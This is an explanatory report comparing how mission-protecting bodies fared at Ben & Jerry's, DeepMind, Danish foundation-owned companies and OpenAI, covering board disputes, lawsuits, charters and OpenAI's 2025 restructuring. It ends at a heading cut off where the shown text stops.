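The ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's and the AI laboratory DeepMind each sold itself to a much larger company on the promise that an independent body would protect its mission. Ben & Jerry's, which Unilever bought in 2000, got a board with written powers, an arrangement that lasted about twenty years before it broke down in public. DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014, got an ethics board about which almost nothing is publicly known.

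### What Unilever agreed to

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded Ben & Jerry's in Vermont in 1978. By 1999 its shares had lost nearly half their peak value, and buyers were interested. To acquire the company, Unilever accepted terms that *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) describes in detail. Ben & Jerry's kept a board of 11. Unilever filled two seats, including the chief executive's. The other nine went to independent directors, who chose their own colleagues and successors. Unilever could remove an independent director only if a majority of the independent directors asked it to.

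The board had "primary responsibility" for the social mission and the brand's integrity. It could stop the chief executive from launching a product, changing product standards, approving marketing, or licensing the trademark if a majority reasonably thought the step would damage that integrity. It also directed the company's charitable giving.

Unilever kept every other power, including control of the finances and the choice of chief executive. It only had to consult one or two directors in good faith about that choice. All the staff reported to the chief executive. The board could therefore forbid certain things, but it had no budget or employees of its own to carry out its decisions.

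These powers came from a contract with the owner, whereas a public benefit corporation's duties come from statute. Ronald Soiefer, then Unilever's chief counsel, thought the contract would last. "It isn't like Unilever can run out the clock," he said. The independent directors later quoted this against Unilever in the Ben & Jerry's Foundation's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026). The board says it prevented the closure of a Vermont factory in 2008 and resisted cheaper ingredients. At times the directors considered suing Unilever, but they kept these disputes private.

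### The dispute over Israel

Avi Zinger had made and sold Ben & Jerry's ice cream in Israel under license since the late 1980s, and he also supplied Israeli settlements in the occupied West Bank. In July 2020 the board, led by Anuradha Mittal, told management to plan how to end sales in the settlements. On July 19, 2021, Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew Zinger's license when it expired at the end of 2022.

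The announcement added that the company would stay in Israel "through a different arrangement". The chief executive had included that sentence against the board's wishes, and the board told NBC that the statement did not reflect its position. Israeli law forbids sellers to discriminate by location, so Fried and Reiter think the company could leave the settlements only by leaving Israel altogether.

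At least half a dozen American states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities, and New York's fund alone held $111 million of its shares. In June 2022 Unilever settled Zinger's lawsuit by giving him the rights to run the Israeli business permanently, including the Hebrew brand name. Ben & Jerry's board sued Unilever the next month, after the transfer had gone through.

Unilever and the Ben & Jerry's board settled in December 2022. Unilever promised to respect the board's authority and to pay $5 million to human rights groups that Mittal would choose, subject to Unilever's reasonable consent. An amendment added $2 million a year to support Palestinian almond farmers for at least ten years. The Forward's *Unilever wins pensioner shareholder case over Ben and Jerry’s Israel boycott* reported that the ice cream stayed on sale across Israel and the West Bank.

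The directors sued again in November 2024. They alleged that Unilever had blocked statements about Gaza and had not made the promised payments. They later alleged that it had also suppressed criticism of President Trump. Unilever denied censoring the company. An arbitrator had already ruled that Unilever acted reasonably when it refused Mittal's first choice of charities.

David Stever, the chief executive, left in 2025 after more than thirty years at the company. The directors say Unilever pushed him out for cooperating with them and did not consult them in good faith. Unilever says he resigned voluntarily, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026). His successor, Jochanan Senf, came from Unilever. In June 2025, after a dispute over an audit, Unilever stopped funding the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, which had been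 receiving about $5 million a year. Greenfield resigned in protest that September.

### Magnum empties the board

Unilever moved its ice cream brands into a separate listed firm, The Magnum Ice Cream Company, in December 2025 and kept just under 20% of it. Magnum then changed Ben & Jerry's bylaws to limit directors to nine years, counting years already served, which made Mittal and two others ineligible. The remaining independent directors left rather than sign a new code of conduct. Two directors remained, both linked to Magnum or Unilever, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry’s Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026).

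Magnum called the changes "wholly aligned with the merger agreement" in a statement quoted in VermontBiz's *Ben & Jerry’s Foundation wins court ruling in lawsuit against Unilever/Magnum*. The former directors reply that the agreement barred Unilever from removing any of them without a majority request. A term limit had the effect of removing three of them, although it was not worded as a removal.

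On August 21, 2026, Judge P. Kevin Castel dismissed seven of the directors' ten claims and part of an eighth. Much of his ruling concerned who may sue, and he found that the board's powers "do not include the right to sue on behalf of Ben & Jerry's" (Inklebarger, 2026, *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry’s claims against Unilever*). He acknowledged tension between this finding and the authority the agreement gave the board. Ben & Jerry's could presumably still sue over a breach, but Magnum controls it. The former directors can challenge the new eligibility rules and pursue the missed payments in their own names.

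Days later, Ben & Jerry's named three new independent directors with backgrounds in fields such as civil rights and free speech (Mirza, 2026, *Ben & Jerry’s adds three board members to boost social mission*). It also signaled that it would replace the foundation. Cohen said the company had appointed the directors improperly, while a spokesperson said the appointments followed the merger agreement (Wells-Spackman, 2026, *Ben & Jerry’s legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga*).

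In September Magnum accused Mittal of putting friends on the board and steering about $350,000 from the foundation to a nonprofit she had founded (Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026)). Her lawyers called this character assassination, and she is suing for defamation. If the accusation is true, someone responsible for protecting the company's mission gained from her position, but no court has ruled on it.

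By December 2026 the foundation planned to close at the end of the year. It blamed Magnum for cutting its funding, an account Magnum called a "mischaracterization". Ben & Jerry's sales had grown 9% so far that year, and the company was still campaigning on subjects such as support for refugees in Britain, according to Brady (2026), in *The CEO running Ben & Jerry's while its cofounder campaigns against the owner*.

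The evidence of mission drift at Ben & Jerry's is therefore mixed. The main alleged change is that the owner now decides what the company may say about the most divisive subjects. The pressure came from politicians and investors in the parent company, who objected to the mission itself, rather than from rival ice cream makers.

### The case against mission guardians

Fried and Reiter use Ben & Jerry's to argue against mission guardians whom investors cannot remove. Their argument has five steps.

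1. A company raises money from investors who want a return, then lets other people decide how much of that return to give up for the mission.
2. A mission such as benefiting society is open-ended, so no pay scheme can reward guardians for serving it well.
3. Guardians who choose their own successors answer to nobody, so neither pay nor the threat of dismissal keeps them on course.
4. They may then do too little, as most critics fear, because founders, investors and employees with shares all press for profit. But they may also do too much and impose heavy losses on investors for the sake of their own reading of the mission.
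5. When they do too much, the reaction can leave the mission worse off than before. Fried and Reiter call this combination "double trouble".

They count two instances, Ben & Jerry's and the OpenAI board's attempt to fire its chief executive in November 2023. They expect future founders to avoid guardians or to let investors remove them, as Anthropic's founders did. They doubt that guardians at one or two AI companies would do society much good, because competitors without guardians would take whatever business those companies gave up.

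Fried and Reiter concede some of their argument's limits. They do not claim that guardians always cause harm, and they note that the Ben & Jerry's board went two decades without a public rupture. Fried served as an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes.

### Too much power or too little

Fried and Reiter study only two cases, and how they chose them matters. They leave out companies whose missions fit their investors' interests, such as Novo Nordisk, a Danish drugmaker controlled by a foundation. They also leave out Bosch because they regard it as having no outside investors. These exclusions make sense for a study of severe conflict, but they remove most of the companies where a guardian and a business have got along. An observer in 2015 might well have put Ben & Jerry's among the companies without a severe conflict.

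The harm to investors is real but hard to measure. Fried and Reiter report that Unilever lost almost $10 billion in market value around the time of the announcement, and Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, gives $20 billion to $26 billion over the following months. But Unilever published disappointing results in the same week, and Fried and Reiter cite a news report whose headline attributes the fall to commodity prices. Even if the boycott caused only a tenth of the $10 billion loss, that $1 billion would be about three times the $326 million Unilever paid for Ben & Jerry's.

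The directors failed in their immediate aim of getting the ice cream out of the settlements, and Zinger went from licensee to owner. Whether the wider mission suffered depends on what it was. Fried and Reiter say that a position on Israel had no place in the company's historical mission, which the merger documents tied to matters such as sustainability and philanthropy. They also say that the charter required the mission to be nonpartisan. The directors point out that Ben & Jerry's had campaigned on Cold War military spending and the Gulf War before Unilever bought it. The directors also won money for Palestinian farmers, though payment is in dispute.

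The same facts also fit the opposite diagnosis, that the directors had too little power. Unilever's chief executive at Ben & Jerry's rewrote their announcement, Unilever transferred the Israeli business over their objections, and its successor changed the rules for sitting on the board. Most of their claims failed because they had no right to bring them. If they had been able to block the transfer, the license would have lapsed. Investors might have lost more, but the mission as the directors saw it would have advanced, so the outcome would not count as double trouble by Fried and Reiter's test.

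Fried and Reiter reply that for more than four years everyone, including Unilever, treated the directors as unremovable, and that the directors did a great deal of damage in that time. Both points can be true, because the board had enough power to start an expensive fight but not enough to win it. Ben & Jerry's is therefore better evidence against giving guardians partial power than against guardians in general. OpenAI's board is harder to explain for anyone who thinks more power would solve the problem, because it had full legal control of the company and still had to back down.

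### DeepMind's ethics board

DeepMind's founders set out in 2010 to build artificial general intelligence, a system with human-level abilities across most tasks. Google bought the London company in January 2014 for a reported £400 million. According to the founders' public statements, Google agreed as a condition of the sale to set up an ethics board and that nobody would use DeepMind's technology for military or intelligence purposes. Demis Hassabis, the chief executive, described the second condition in a 2015 interview.

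The details come from press reports. In 2019 the Economist's magazine 1843 reported that Google and DeepMind had signed an "Ethics and Safety Review Agreement", which would put any artificial general intelligence that DeepMind built under the ethics board's control. If that is accurate, the board had far more formal authority than Ben & Jerry's directors ever had. But Google did not publish the agreement, name the members or disclose any decision, so outsiders cannot tell whether the board ever restrained anything.

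DeepMind's leaders then spent years seeking a stronger guarantee. According to the Wall Street Journal in May 2021, they wanted a legal structure like those nonprofits use, because they thought no single corporation should control such powerful technology. They told staff about the plan at a retreat in 2017. The Journal, citing unnamed people familiar with the talks, reported that DeepMind told employees in April 2021 that the talks had ended without a deal. A body made up mostly of senior Google executives would oversee its work.

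DeepMind's published accounts help explain why it could not insist. It lost £477 million in 2019, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, waived £1.1 billion of its debts. In 2020 it made its first profit, but nearly all its revenue came from other Alphabet companies. Google had little reason to give up control of a laboratory it had paid for. In April 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI research group.

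### Google drops its ban on weapons

Google published its wider policy on weapons. In 2018 thousands of employees protested against a Pentagon contract to analyze drone footage. Google let the contract lapse and issued AI principles that listed applications it would not pursue, including weapons and any surveillance that violated international norms. That October it withdrew from bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit the principles.

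In February 2025 Google removed the list. In the new version, Google promises human oversight and respect for international law but rules out no category of work. It wrote in a blog post that "there's a global competition taking place for AI leadership" and that democracies should lead it. That July the US Defense Department awarded Google a contract worth up to $200 million. In December the department made Google DeepMind's Gemini model available to military staff. No public document records whether the 2014 condition had formally ended by then.

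### Who could hold the owner to its word

| Promise | Who could enforce it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Ben & Jerry's directors choose their successors | The directors, at least in part | Magnum's new rules emptied the board; a challenge continues |
| The board protects the mission and brand | Ben & Jerry's itself, which the owner controls | The judge dismissed most claims |
| Unilever makes the payments it agreed to in 2022 | The directors, in their own names | The claims continue |
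| An ethics board oversees DeepMind | Unknown, perhaps the founders | It published no decisions |
| No military use of DeepMind's technology | Unknown, perhaps the founders | The Pentagon now uses Gemini |
| Google does not build AI for weapons | Nobody outside Google | Google withdrew the promise in 2025 |

The narrowest promises, to pay fixed sums, have held up best in court so far. Similarly, American hospitals kept the services that tax rules named, but their general duty to the community restrained them much less. Neither Ben & Jerry's nor DeepMind had a public official with the power to step in, as Maryland's insurance commissioner did at CareFirst.

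When the promises became inconvenient, Unilever wanted to end a political fight that was costing it far more than the brand was worth to it, while Google wanted to keep a technology that had become central to its business, and later to sell it to governments. Competition is a plausible cause only at Google, which cited it as a reason, though a company may also cite competition to justify work it wanted to do anyway.

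Mustafa Suleyman, one of DeepMind's three founders, left Google in 2022. The other two, Hassabis and Shane Legg, still worked there when the policy changed, so enforcing the 2014 terms would have meant challenging their employer. Hassabis co-wrote the blog post that announced the new principles.

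## Companies controlled by foundations

Ben & Jerry's directors had powers over a company that someone else owned. Many Danish founders avoided this weakness by making the mission's guardian the controlling owner. They used an industrial foundation, a nonprofit that has no owners of its own and controls an ordinary trading company. Thomsen's *Foundation Ownership and Firm Performance* (2018) estimates that such companies, including the drugmaker Novo Nordisk, the brewer Carlsberg and the shipping company Maersk, account for 5% of Danish employment, half of the country's research and development, and 70% of its stock market value. The Carlsberg Foundation has controlled its brewery since the 1880s, so foundation control is the main candidate for a structure that lasts.

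### How an industrial foundation works

The founder gives the foundation a controlling block of shares, usually late in life, and can never take the shares back. Until 1987 Danish law exempted such gifts from inheritance, wealth and capital gains taxes. Hansmann and Thomsen think many founders also wanted the company to outlive them as a kind of monument (*The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms*, 2018).

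The foundation's directors usually choose their own successors. Shareholders cannot vote them out, and nobody can buy the company against their will. The directors receive fixed pay and no share options. Their pay averaged about $13,000 a year in Hansmann and Thomsen's sample, a third of what directors of other listed companies received. The average director was 64, so few can have hoped for a better job later.

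A foundation can keep control while owning a minority of the capital if its shares carry extra votes. Suppose a company has 100 shares, and the foundation's 25 carry ten votes each while the other 75 carry one. The foundation then has 250 of the 325 votes, or 77%, but receives a quarter of the dividends. Novo Nordisk and Carlsberg have roughly this kind of split, according to Novo Nordisk Foundation (2025) and Carlsberg Foundation's *Asset management & investments* (2025).

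| | Novo Nordisk Foundation | Carlsberg Foundation |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the company's capital | More than 25% | 29.6% |
| Share of the votes | More than 70% | 77.3% |
| Holding the charter requires | A majority of the votes | At least 51% of the votes |
| Main uses of the dividends | Medical research and other scientific, humanitarian and social causes | Science, the humanities and a museum of national history |

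The foundation that controls Carlsberg, one of the world's largest brewers, is unusual because its five directors are all scholars, elected by the Royal Danish Academy of Sciences and Letters from among its own members.

The Danish Business Authority reviews each new foundation's registration, as Philea's *Legal Environment for Philanthropy in Europe* (2024) explains, and then checks that the foundation obeys the law and its charter. The authority can demand information and replace a board, but it cannot overrule business decisions. Poor management is not enough to justify removing a board, and Hansmann and Thomsen knew of only one recent removal, at a foundation set up to escape creditors. Private parties generally cannot sue the directors for mismanagement.

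### Charters that bend

A foundation's board can propose changes to its charter, but the authority has to approve them, and a change of purpose also needs permission from the Ministry of Justice. The working paper *The Charters of Industrial Foundations* (Thomsen and Degn, 2014) compared 118 charters as they stood in 2010 and 2014. Most provisions stayed the same, but some foundations had removed bans on selling their company, and more had explicit permission to sell by 2014.

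The Carlsberg Foundation has twice loosened a charter rule on its ownership of Carlsberg so that the company could raise capital more easily. From 1970 the foundation had to own at least 51% of the company's share capital. If Carlsberg issued new shares, the foundation had to buy about half of them or stop the issue. In 2007 it lowered the minimum to just over 25% of the capital, with 51% of the votes, so that Carlsberg could raise money without a matching contribution from the foundation. Carlsberg used this freedom in 2008 to buy the British brewer Scottish & Newcastle with Heineken. In 2013 the foundation dropped the minimum for capital, again to make it easier for Carlsberg to issue shares, according to Carlsberg Foundation's *Ownership of Carlsberg A/S* (2024).

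The charter also lets the foundation give up control of Carlsberg's brewing subsidiaries if the foundation's directors think this is necessary to keep Carlsberg competitive. The foundation would still have to keep enough influence to preserve the brand and continue brewing in Denmark. Competition has therefore changed the terms of the foundation's ownership but has not ended its control.

### Survival, debt and profit

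*Industrial foundations as long-term owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) compared 394 foundation-owned firms with about 50,000 other Danish companies, using data from 2003 to 2012.

| | Foundation-owned firms | Other firms |
|---|---|---|
| Equity as a share of assets | 52% | 42% |
| Firms that closed or disappeared in a merger | 1.5% | 2.8% |
| Chance of surviving past 40 years | 30% | 10% |
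| Firms alive at age 30 that were still alive at 60 | 70% | 20% |

The foundation-owned firms were much larger, averaging 817 employees against 38, and large firms fail less often. They still had fewer closures and less debt after adjustment for size, profitability and industry. But when they were compared with family firms, the difference in closures was no longer statistically significant, and the gap in equity shrank to about six percentage points. Part of the advantage may therefore come from having a committed owner of any kind.

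Managers generally left foundation-owned firms less often than other firms. But a year of losses raised departures more at foundation-owned firms than at family firms, so these foundations are not especially lenient owners. A foundation board can dismiss a failing manager without the family ties that can complicate the decision at a family firm.

Evidence on the profitability of foundation-owned companies is mixed. A study of large Danish companies from 1982 to 1992, cited in Thomsen's review, found no significant difference in returns between foundation-owned companies and others, though foundation-owned companies had steadier earnings. A later study, covering 2000 to 2012, found that large foundation-owned companies earned more on their assets than other large companies, while small ones earned less than other small companies. Foundation-owned companies also grew more slowly, by 4.8% a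 year compared with 6.7% for other companies. Thomsen attributes some of this gap to foundations' reluctance to borrow for acquisitions or dilute their control.

Thomsen has written or co-written most of the Danish research, and the Novo Nordisk and Carlsberg foundations have helped fund the project behind it. German results are a little less favorable. *Foundation Owned Firms in Germany* (Draheim and Franke, 2015) reports somewhat weaker financial performance at foundation-owned firms than at matched family firms. In another German study that Thomsen cites, share prices rose when foundations announced they were reducing their stakes, which suggests that investors think foundation control lowers a company's value.

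### Did foundations get the better companies?

Founders rarely create a perpetual foundation to preserve a failing business. A company also has to survive until its founder gives it away, often about 30 years, so companies that fail early never enter the foundation-owned group. The comparison of firms that had reached age 30 removes only part of this bias, because a company given away when it was 50 years old must also have survived the 20 years after age 30.

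Hansmann and Thomsen doubt that foundation-owned companies owe their results to a good start. Half the companies in their sample had belonged to foundations for more than five decades, and a serious weakness in this form of ownership should have shown by then. But they also note a bias in profit comparisons. Foreign buyers often take over the most profitable Danish companies and remove them from the local stock exchange, while foundations usually refuse to sell. The remaining investor-owned companies may therefore look less profitable than the full group would have.

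In a more direct test, Kuhn and Thomsen compared companies that switched to foundation ownership with similar companies that did not. They found no significant change in performance after the switch, according to Thomsen's summary of their 2015 working paper. This suggests that foundation ownership has little effect on profits.

Danish savings banks provide a test of foundation control in companies where no successful founder chose it. A 1988 law let savings associations become listed companies controlled by foundations. Of the 17 that did, only six survived to 2009. Critics partly blamed the foundations' directors for failing to restrain risky lending. Hansmann and Thomsen suggest that directors work harder when they see themselves as heirs to an admired founder, whom these banks lacked. But the banks had also performed poorly before they converted, so their record equally supports the view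 that foundations do well when they receive good companies.

Lack of owners alone does not explain the failures. Norwegian savings banks, which had no shareholders, earned 0.88% on their assets between 1985 and 2002, compared with 0.32% at commercial banks, according to research that Thomsen cites. The savings banks had been more cautious before a banking crisis. Thomsen and colleagues accept that founders probably choose foundations for companies that already suit long-term ownership. The evidence therefore shows that well-established companies can compete for decades under an owner that investors cannot remove, but not that foundation ownership would rescue a weak company or suit a young one.

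### What the foundations protect

A company can serve a mission by earning profits for a foundation to spend on it, or by accepting limits on how it earns those profits. Suppose a foundation owns 25% of a drugmaker whose million patients each pay $1,000 a year. The company raises the annual price by $100, loses no patients, and distributes all the extra money as dividends. Patients then pay $100 million more a year, of which the foundation gets $25 million for medical research and other shareholders get $75 million. The increase helps a foundation whose mission is to fund research, but one whose mission is affordable medicine should have stopped it.

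Most Danish foundation charters protect the company and its capacity to give. Thomsen and Degn found that 64% of them named securing the company as a goal. Many also had a general charitable purpose, and 38% allowed gifts to the founder's family. The Hempel Foundation, which controls a paint company, must first secure the company's continuation and then support charity from what remains, an order that Hansmann and Thomsen call typical.

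The Novo Nordisk Foundation's first purpose is to provide a stable basis for its companies' business and research, followed by support for medical research and other good causes. According to Thomsen and Degn, its charter also requires the foundation to ensure that the companies follow the group's vision and values. This requirement could in principle restrain a company's conduct, but it does not specify any price, product or practice to avoid.

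Carlsberg's charter comes closer to limiting how profits are made. It requires the foundation to use its influence so that the breweries pursue the best possible beer "regardless of immediate profit". But better beer may sell better, and an outside supervisor would struggle to prove that a recipe was not good enough. The charter's most specific restriction is that the foundation may never sell a particular site in Copenhagen's Valby district or allow a pub on it.

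Foundation ownership may still affect conduct that charters do not mention. Thomsen reports that Danish foundation-owned companies pay their employees well and dismiss them less often. But Draheim and Franke found that German foundation-owned firms hired and fired in much the same way as matched family firms. IE University's *How Foundation Ownership Drives Sustainable Success* describes a 28-country study in which foundation-owned firms scored about eight percentage points higher than conventional ones on environmental, social and governance ratings, though such ratings are a crude measure of conduct. The founders who chose a foundation may also have already run their companies differently.

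### Novo Nordisk replaces its board

In 2025 the Novo Nordisk Foundation used its votes to change Novo Nordisk's leadership. The company had appointed a new chief executive, Mike Doustdar, that August to revive sales of its weight-loss drug Wegovy, according to Deccan Herald's *Who's on Novo Nordisk's board after major shakeup*. Its board then proposed adding a few directors with new skills while keeping some continuity. The foundation wanted a more extensive change, and by October 21 the two sides had failed to agree (Novo Nordisk, 2025).

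On November 14, seven directors stepped down, including the chair, Helge Lund. Shareholders elected Lars Rebien Sørensen, the foundation's chair and a former chief executive of the company, to replace Lund. Investors other than the foundation owned up to three quarters of the shares but had less than 30% of the votes, so they could not have blocked the change.

The foundation said that the company needed new skills and perspectives on its board, and that its market was moving too fast to wait for the annual meeting in March. It wanted Sørensen to chair the board for two to three years, support the new management in "regaining the company's growth momentum", and find a lasting successor. It said the quick renewal was in the interest of the company and its shareholders. None of these reasons concerned drug prices, patients' access to medicine or research that the market would not pay for.

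The foundation therefore acted to keep the company competitive. It could fairly claim to be serving its mission too, because its charter lists the stability of the business as a purpose and the company's dividends pay for its grants. An investor worried about falling sales might have demanded much the same. The episode is good evidence that the foundation can act quickly against a board, but weak evidence that it would give up profit for patients.

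The foundation is now less detached from the company because its own chair also leads the company's board. Hansmann and Thomsen found that companies tended to earn more when their foundation was more detached from them, for example with a largely separate board and its own office. If the recovery plan fails, the foundation will have to judge work that its own chair oversaw.

### Have such guardians been tried?

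Bodies able to overrule investors have a long record, so the claim that they have hardly been tried is wrong if taken literally. Denmark had about 1,100 industrial foundations when Hansmann and Thomsen drew their sample, though many controlled only small businesses. The German engineering company Bosch and the Indian conglomerate Tata have similar owners. Fried and Reiter's study of severe conflicts does not cover this record.

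That record is much weaker evidence about guardians whose mission would cost investors money. A foundation that relies on dividends and a pension fund that owns the same shares both want the company to prosper. They may disagree about debt, takeovers or the pace of growth, and the Danish foundations have often been more cautious. But Thomsen and colleagues measured ownership, debt, management and survival, not how often a foundation made its company give up a profitable product or charge less than customers would pay.

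There is little American evidence on such companies because a 1969 law effectively stops private foundations from controlling them, by taxing holdings above 20% of the voting shares, with few exceptions. Congress feared that owning a company could itself cause mission drift, with foundations becoming so absorbed in running a business, or "in meeting competition", that they would neglect their charitable work.

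A foundation that exists to fund good works does not always need to keep its company. Britain's Wellcome Trust once controlled a drugmaker, which later merged with Glaxo. The trust is now purely a charity and funds a large part of Britain's privately financed research. It could give up control of the company and continue making grants because the grants depended on the trust's wealth. If a foundation's mission is instead to limit how its company behaves, the money from a sale cannot replace control.

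The Danish precedent also applies less well to companies that need a lot of outside capital. Thomsen and colleagues think foundation control suits companies that can pay for much of their own growth. Carlsberg was already an established, profitable brewer when its foundation loosened the charter to allow more outside investment. OpenAI, under its own controlling nonprofit, needed billions from investors before it earned a profit, and a young company in that position has much less power to set the terms.

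## OpenAI

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory. In June 2026 it filed confidentially to sell shares to the public, though a nonprofit still formally controls it. OpenAI's leaders have attributed most of the changes between those dates to the cost of building advanced AI. The main pressure on OpenAI has therefore been competition for capital, whereas Blue Cross plans risked losing customers.

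### A nonprofit that needed billions

Sam Altman, Elon Musk and several researchers announced OpenAI in December 2015. They wanted to develop AI "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", and chose a nonprofit because it would owe nothing to shareholders. Their long-term concern was artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work.

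In April 2018 OpenAI published a charter on how it would pursue its mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. Its leaders wrote that they feared "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". They promised to stop competing with another project and start helping it if it shared their values, took safety seriously and came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years. But OpenAI alone judges whether a rival shares its values and how close it is, so its leaders could avoid keeping the promise if they wanted to.

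OpenAI's leaders said they would need billions of dollars for computing and for hiring and keeping researchers, far more than donors were giving. In March 2019 they created a for-profit subsidiary, controlled by the nonprofit, that could sell equity to investors and give it to employees. The first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and anything above that cap would go to the nonprofit. OpenAI advised investors to view their money "in the spirit of a donation", according to the Harvard Law Review's *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), and reserved the rights to AGI itself for the nonprofit. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July and about $10 billion more in January 2023.

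### Five days in November 2023

On November 17, 2023, four of the nonprofit's six directors fired Altman, the chief executive, saying he had been "not consistently candid in his communications" with them. Investors had no vote on the board and could not legally stop the firing. But within days more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to resign and follow Altman to Microsoft, which promised jobs to all of them. The signers included Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and one of the four directors. By November 22 Altman was back, and most of the directors who had fired him were leaving.

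*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* explains the board's defeat by adapting a theory about listed companies from the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales. Suppose a bidder offers a high price for a clean company and plans to raise its profits by polluting. Each small shareholder knows one vote will not decide the outcome, so even those who dislike pollution take the money. The board expects such bids, so it has the company pollute first to keep the share price up and the directors in their seats. Hart and Zingales call this amoral drift, and their remedies take power away from shareholders.

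OpenAI had already limited its investors' power, but it had given large profit stakes to people and firms it could not do without. The Harvard Law Review chapter calls them superstakeholders. A young AI company cannot pay scarce researchers enough in cash, and banks are reluctant to lend to it, so it pays the researchers in equity. Microsoft also supplied the computing power that OpenAI needed. Employees and a computing supplier have more power than an investor who can refuse to put in more money, because they can stop the work altogether.

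Much of what happened in November 2023 fits this argument. Employees were about to sell some of their equity to the investment firm Thrive Capital, in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $80 billion, nearly three times its value a year earlier. Altman's firing put the sale at risk, and some investors considered marking OpenAI's equity down to zero. The sale went through in February 2024, after he returned.

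But profit stakes cannot be the whole explanation. Employees who left for Microsoft would have lost much of the value of their OpenAI equity unless Microsoft made up the difference. They had power because they were hard to replace and had somewhere else to go. Researchers on plain salaries would have had the same power. Many employees also trusted Altman, and the directors had barely explained their decision. The chapter presents its account as speculation.

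It is also unclear whether the mission and profit were in conflict. Helen Toner, one of the four directors who fired Altman, said they did so to make OpenAI "more able to achieve its mission". The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed the events for the new board, concluded in March 2024 that the cause was a breakdown in trust, not concerns about product safety, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances. If WilmerHale was right, the events of November 2023 showed that the nonprofit could not dismiss a popular chief executive, but not whether it could make the company give up profit for safety.

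Staff did not revolt when the Novo Nordisk Foundation changed Novo Nordisk's board in 2025, but the foundation was demanding faster growth, which employees and investors also had reason to want.

### The plan to end nonprofit control

In October 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion from investors who could reportedly ask for their money back if it did not restructure within two years. That December its board proposed to turn the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation (PBC) that would run the business without the nonprofit. The board said investors needed "conventional equity and less structural bespokeness" to provide capital on the scale required. The nonprofit would have kept some shares, with no more control than any other minority shareholder, and worked on health care, education and science.

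Former employees, law professors and charities asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop the plan. Both officials had authority over OpenAI's charitable assets, as their counterparts had in the Blue Cross conversions. On May 5, 2025, after talks with both offices, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control.

OpenAI would still remove the caps on investors' returns. Altman wrote that they had made sense when one AGI developer might dominate, but not in "a world of many great AGI companies". He was saying fairly directly that competition had made OpenAI's original terms unworkable. Investors who could buy uncapped shares in a rival had less reason to accept a cap.

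OpenAI completed its restructuring on October 28, 2025. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the new public benefit corporation, Microsoft received about 27%, and employees and other investors received the rest. Taylor (2025), the board chair, wrote in *Built to benefit everyone* that the nonprofit now had "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives".

Not For Private Gain, a coalition that had opposed the original restructuring plan, compared the old structure, that plan and the outcome in its *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025).

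| | 2019 to 2025 | Plan of December 2024 | Since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the mission outrank profit? | Yes | No | Only in safety and security decisions |
| What does the nonprofit control? | The whole business | Nothing beyond its shares | The choice of directors, and safety decisions |
| Does the nonprofit govern AGI? | Yes | No | No |
| Does the promise to stop and assist a rival apply? | Yes | Not by default | Yes, as a published principle |
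| What is the nonprofit's financial stake? | About 2%, plus all profit above the caps | Roughly 9% to 19% | 26%, plus a right to more shares |

OpenAI's retreat in May 2025 counts against a strong version of the superstakeholder argument. Employees and investors stood to gain if OpenAI became a conventional company, yet two attorneys general preserved some of the nonprofit's powers. Employees could force out directors by threatening to resign, but that threat gives them much less power over an attorney general.

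### What the attorneys general required

The attorneys general agreed not to object to the restructuring in return for 20 commitments, including a promise to keep OpenAI in California. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) describes the commitments as the result of a year and a half of investigation and extensive negotiations.

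OpenAI's most unusual commitment is that its directors may consider only the mission when deciding questions of safety and security, without the balancing of interests that PBC law normally requires. Suppose a new model passes every required test but some directors still think it dangerous, and a two-month delay would cost $3 billion in sales. An ordinary PBC's board could weigh the lost sales against the danger, but OpenAI's board must disregard them. The usual balancing still applies to its decisions about lobbying, advertising and prices.

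The foundation's Safety and Security Committee oversees how the company develops and releases models. It can require extra precautions or halt a release, even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release. Its chair, Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, may not sit on the PBC's board, though he can observe its meetings. Not For Private Gain points out that the committee's powers are only partly public, and that an unreleased OpenAI document from September 2024 apparently defines the rest.

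The foundation alone appoints the PBC's directors, and it can remove them. Other shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If votes follow shareholdings, the foundation's 26% could not block such a vote, but about nine tenths of the other 74% would have to support it, which is impossible without Microsoft. The foundation would choose the replacements.

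Public officials can enforce OpenAI's commitments, unlike the promises made to Ben & Jerry's. The foundation must give the attorneys general 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control or a change to the PBC's mission. Senior executives must be available to meet them every quarter. If the foundation lets a dangerous release go ahead for commercial reasons, the attorneys general can take its directors to court.

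The attorneys general also required the PBC to adopt the 2018 charter as its principles. But the charter's promise to stop competing with a safer rival is not in the company's certificate of incorporation, so it is not legally binding. Altman said in August 2026 that he expected OpenAI to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of the year. If he is right, some rivals are probably close too, and whether the promise applies may depend on whether OpenAI considers any of them sufficiently aligned and safety-conscious. OpenAI has said little about how it would decide.

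### The price of removing the caps

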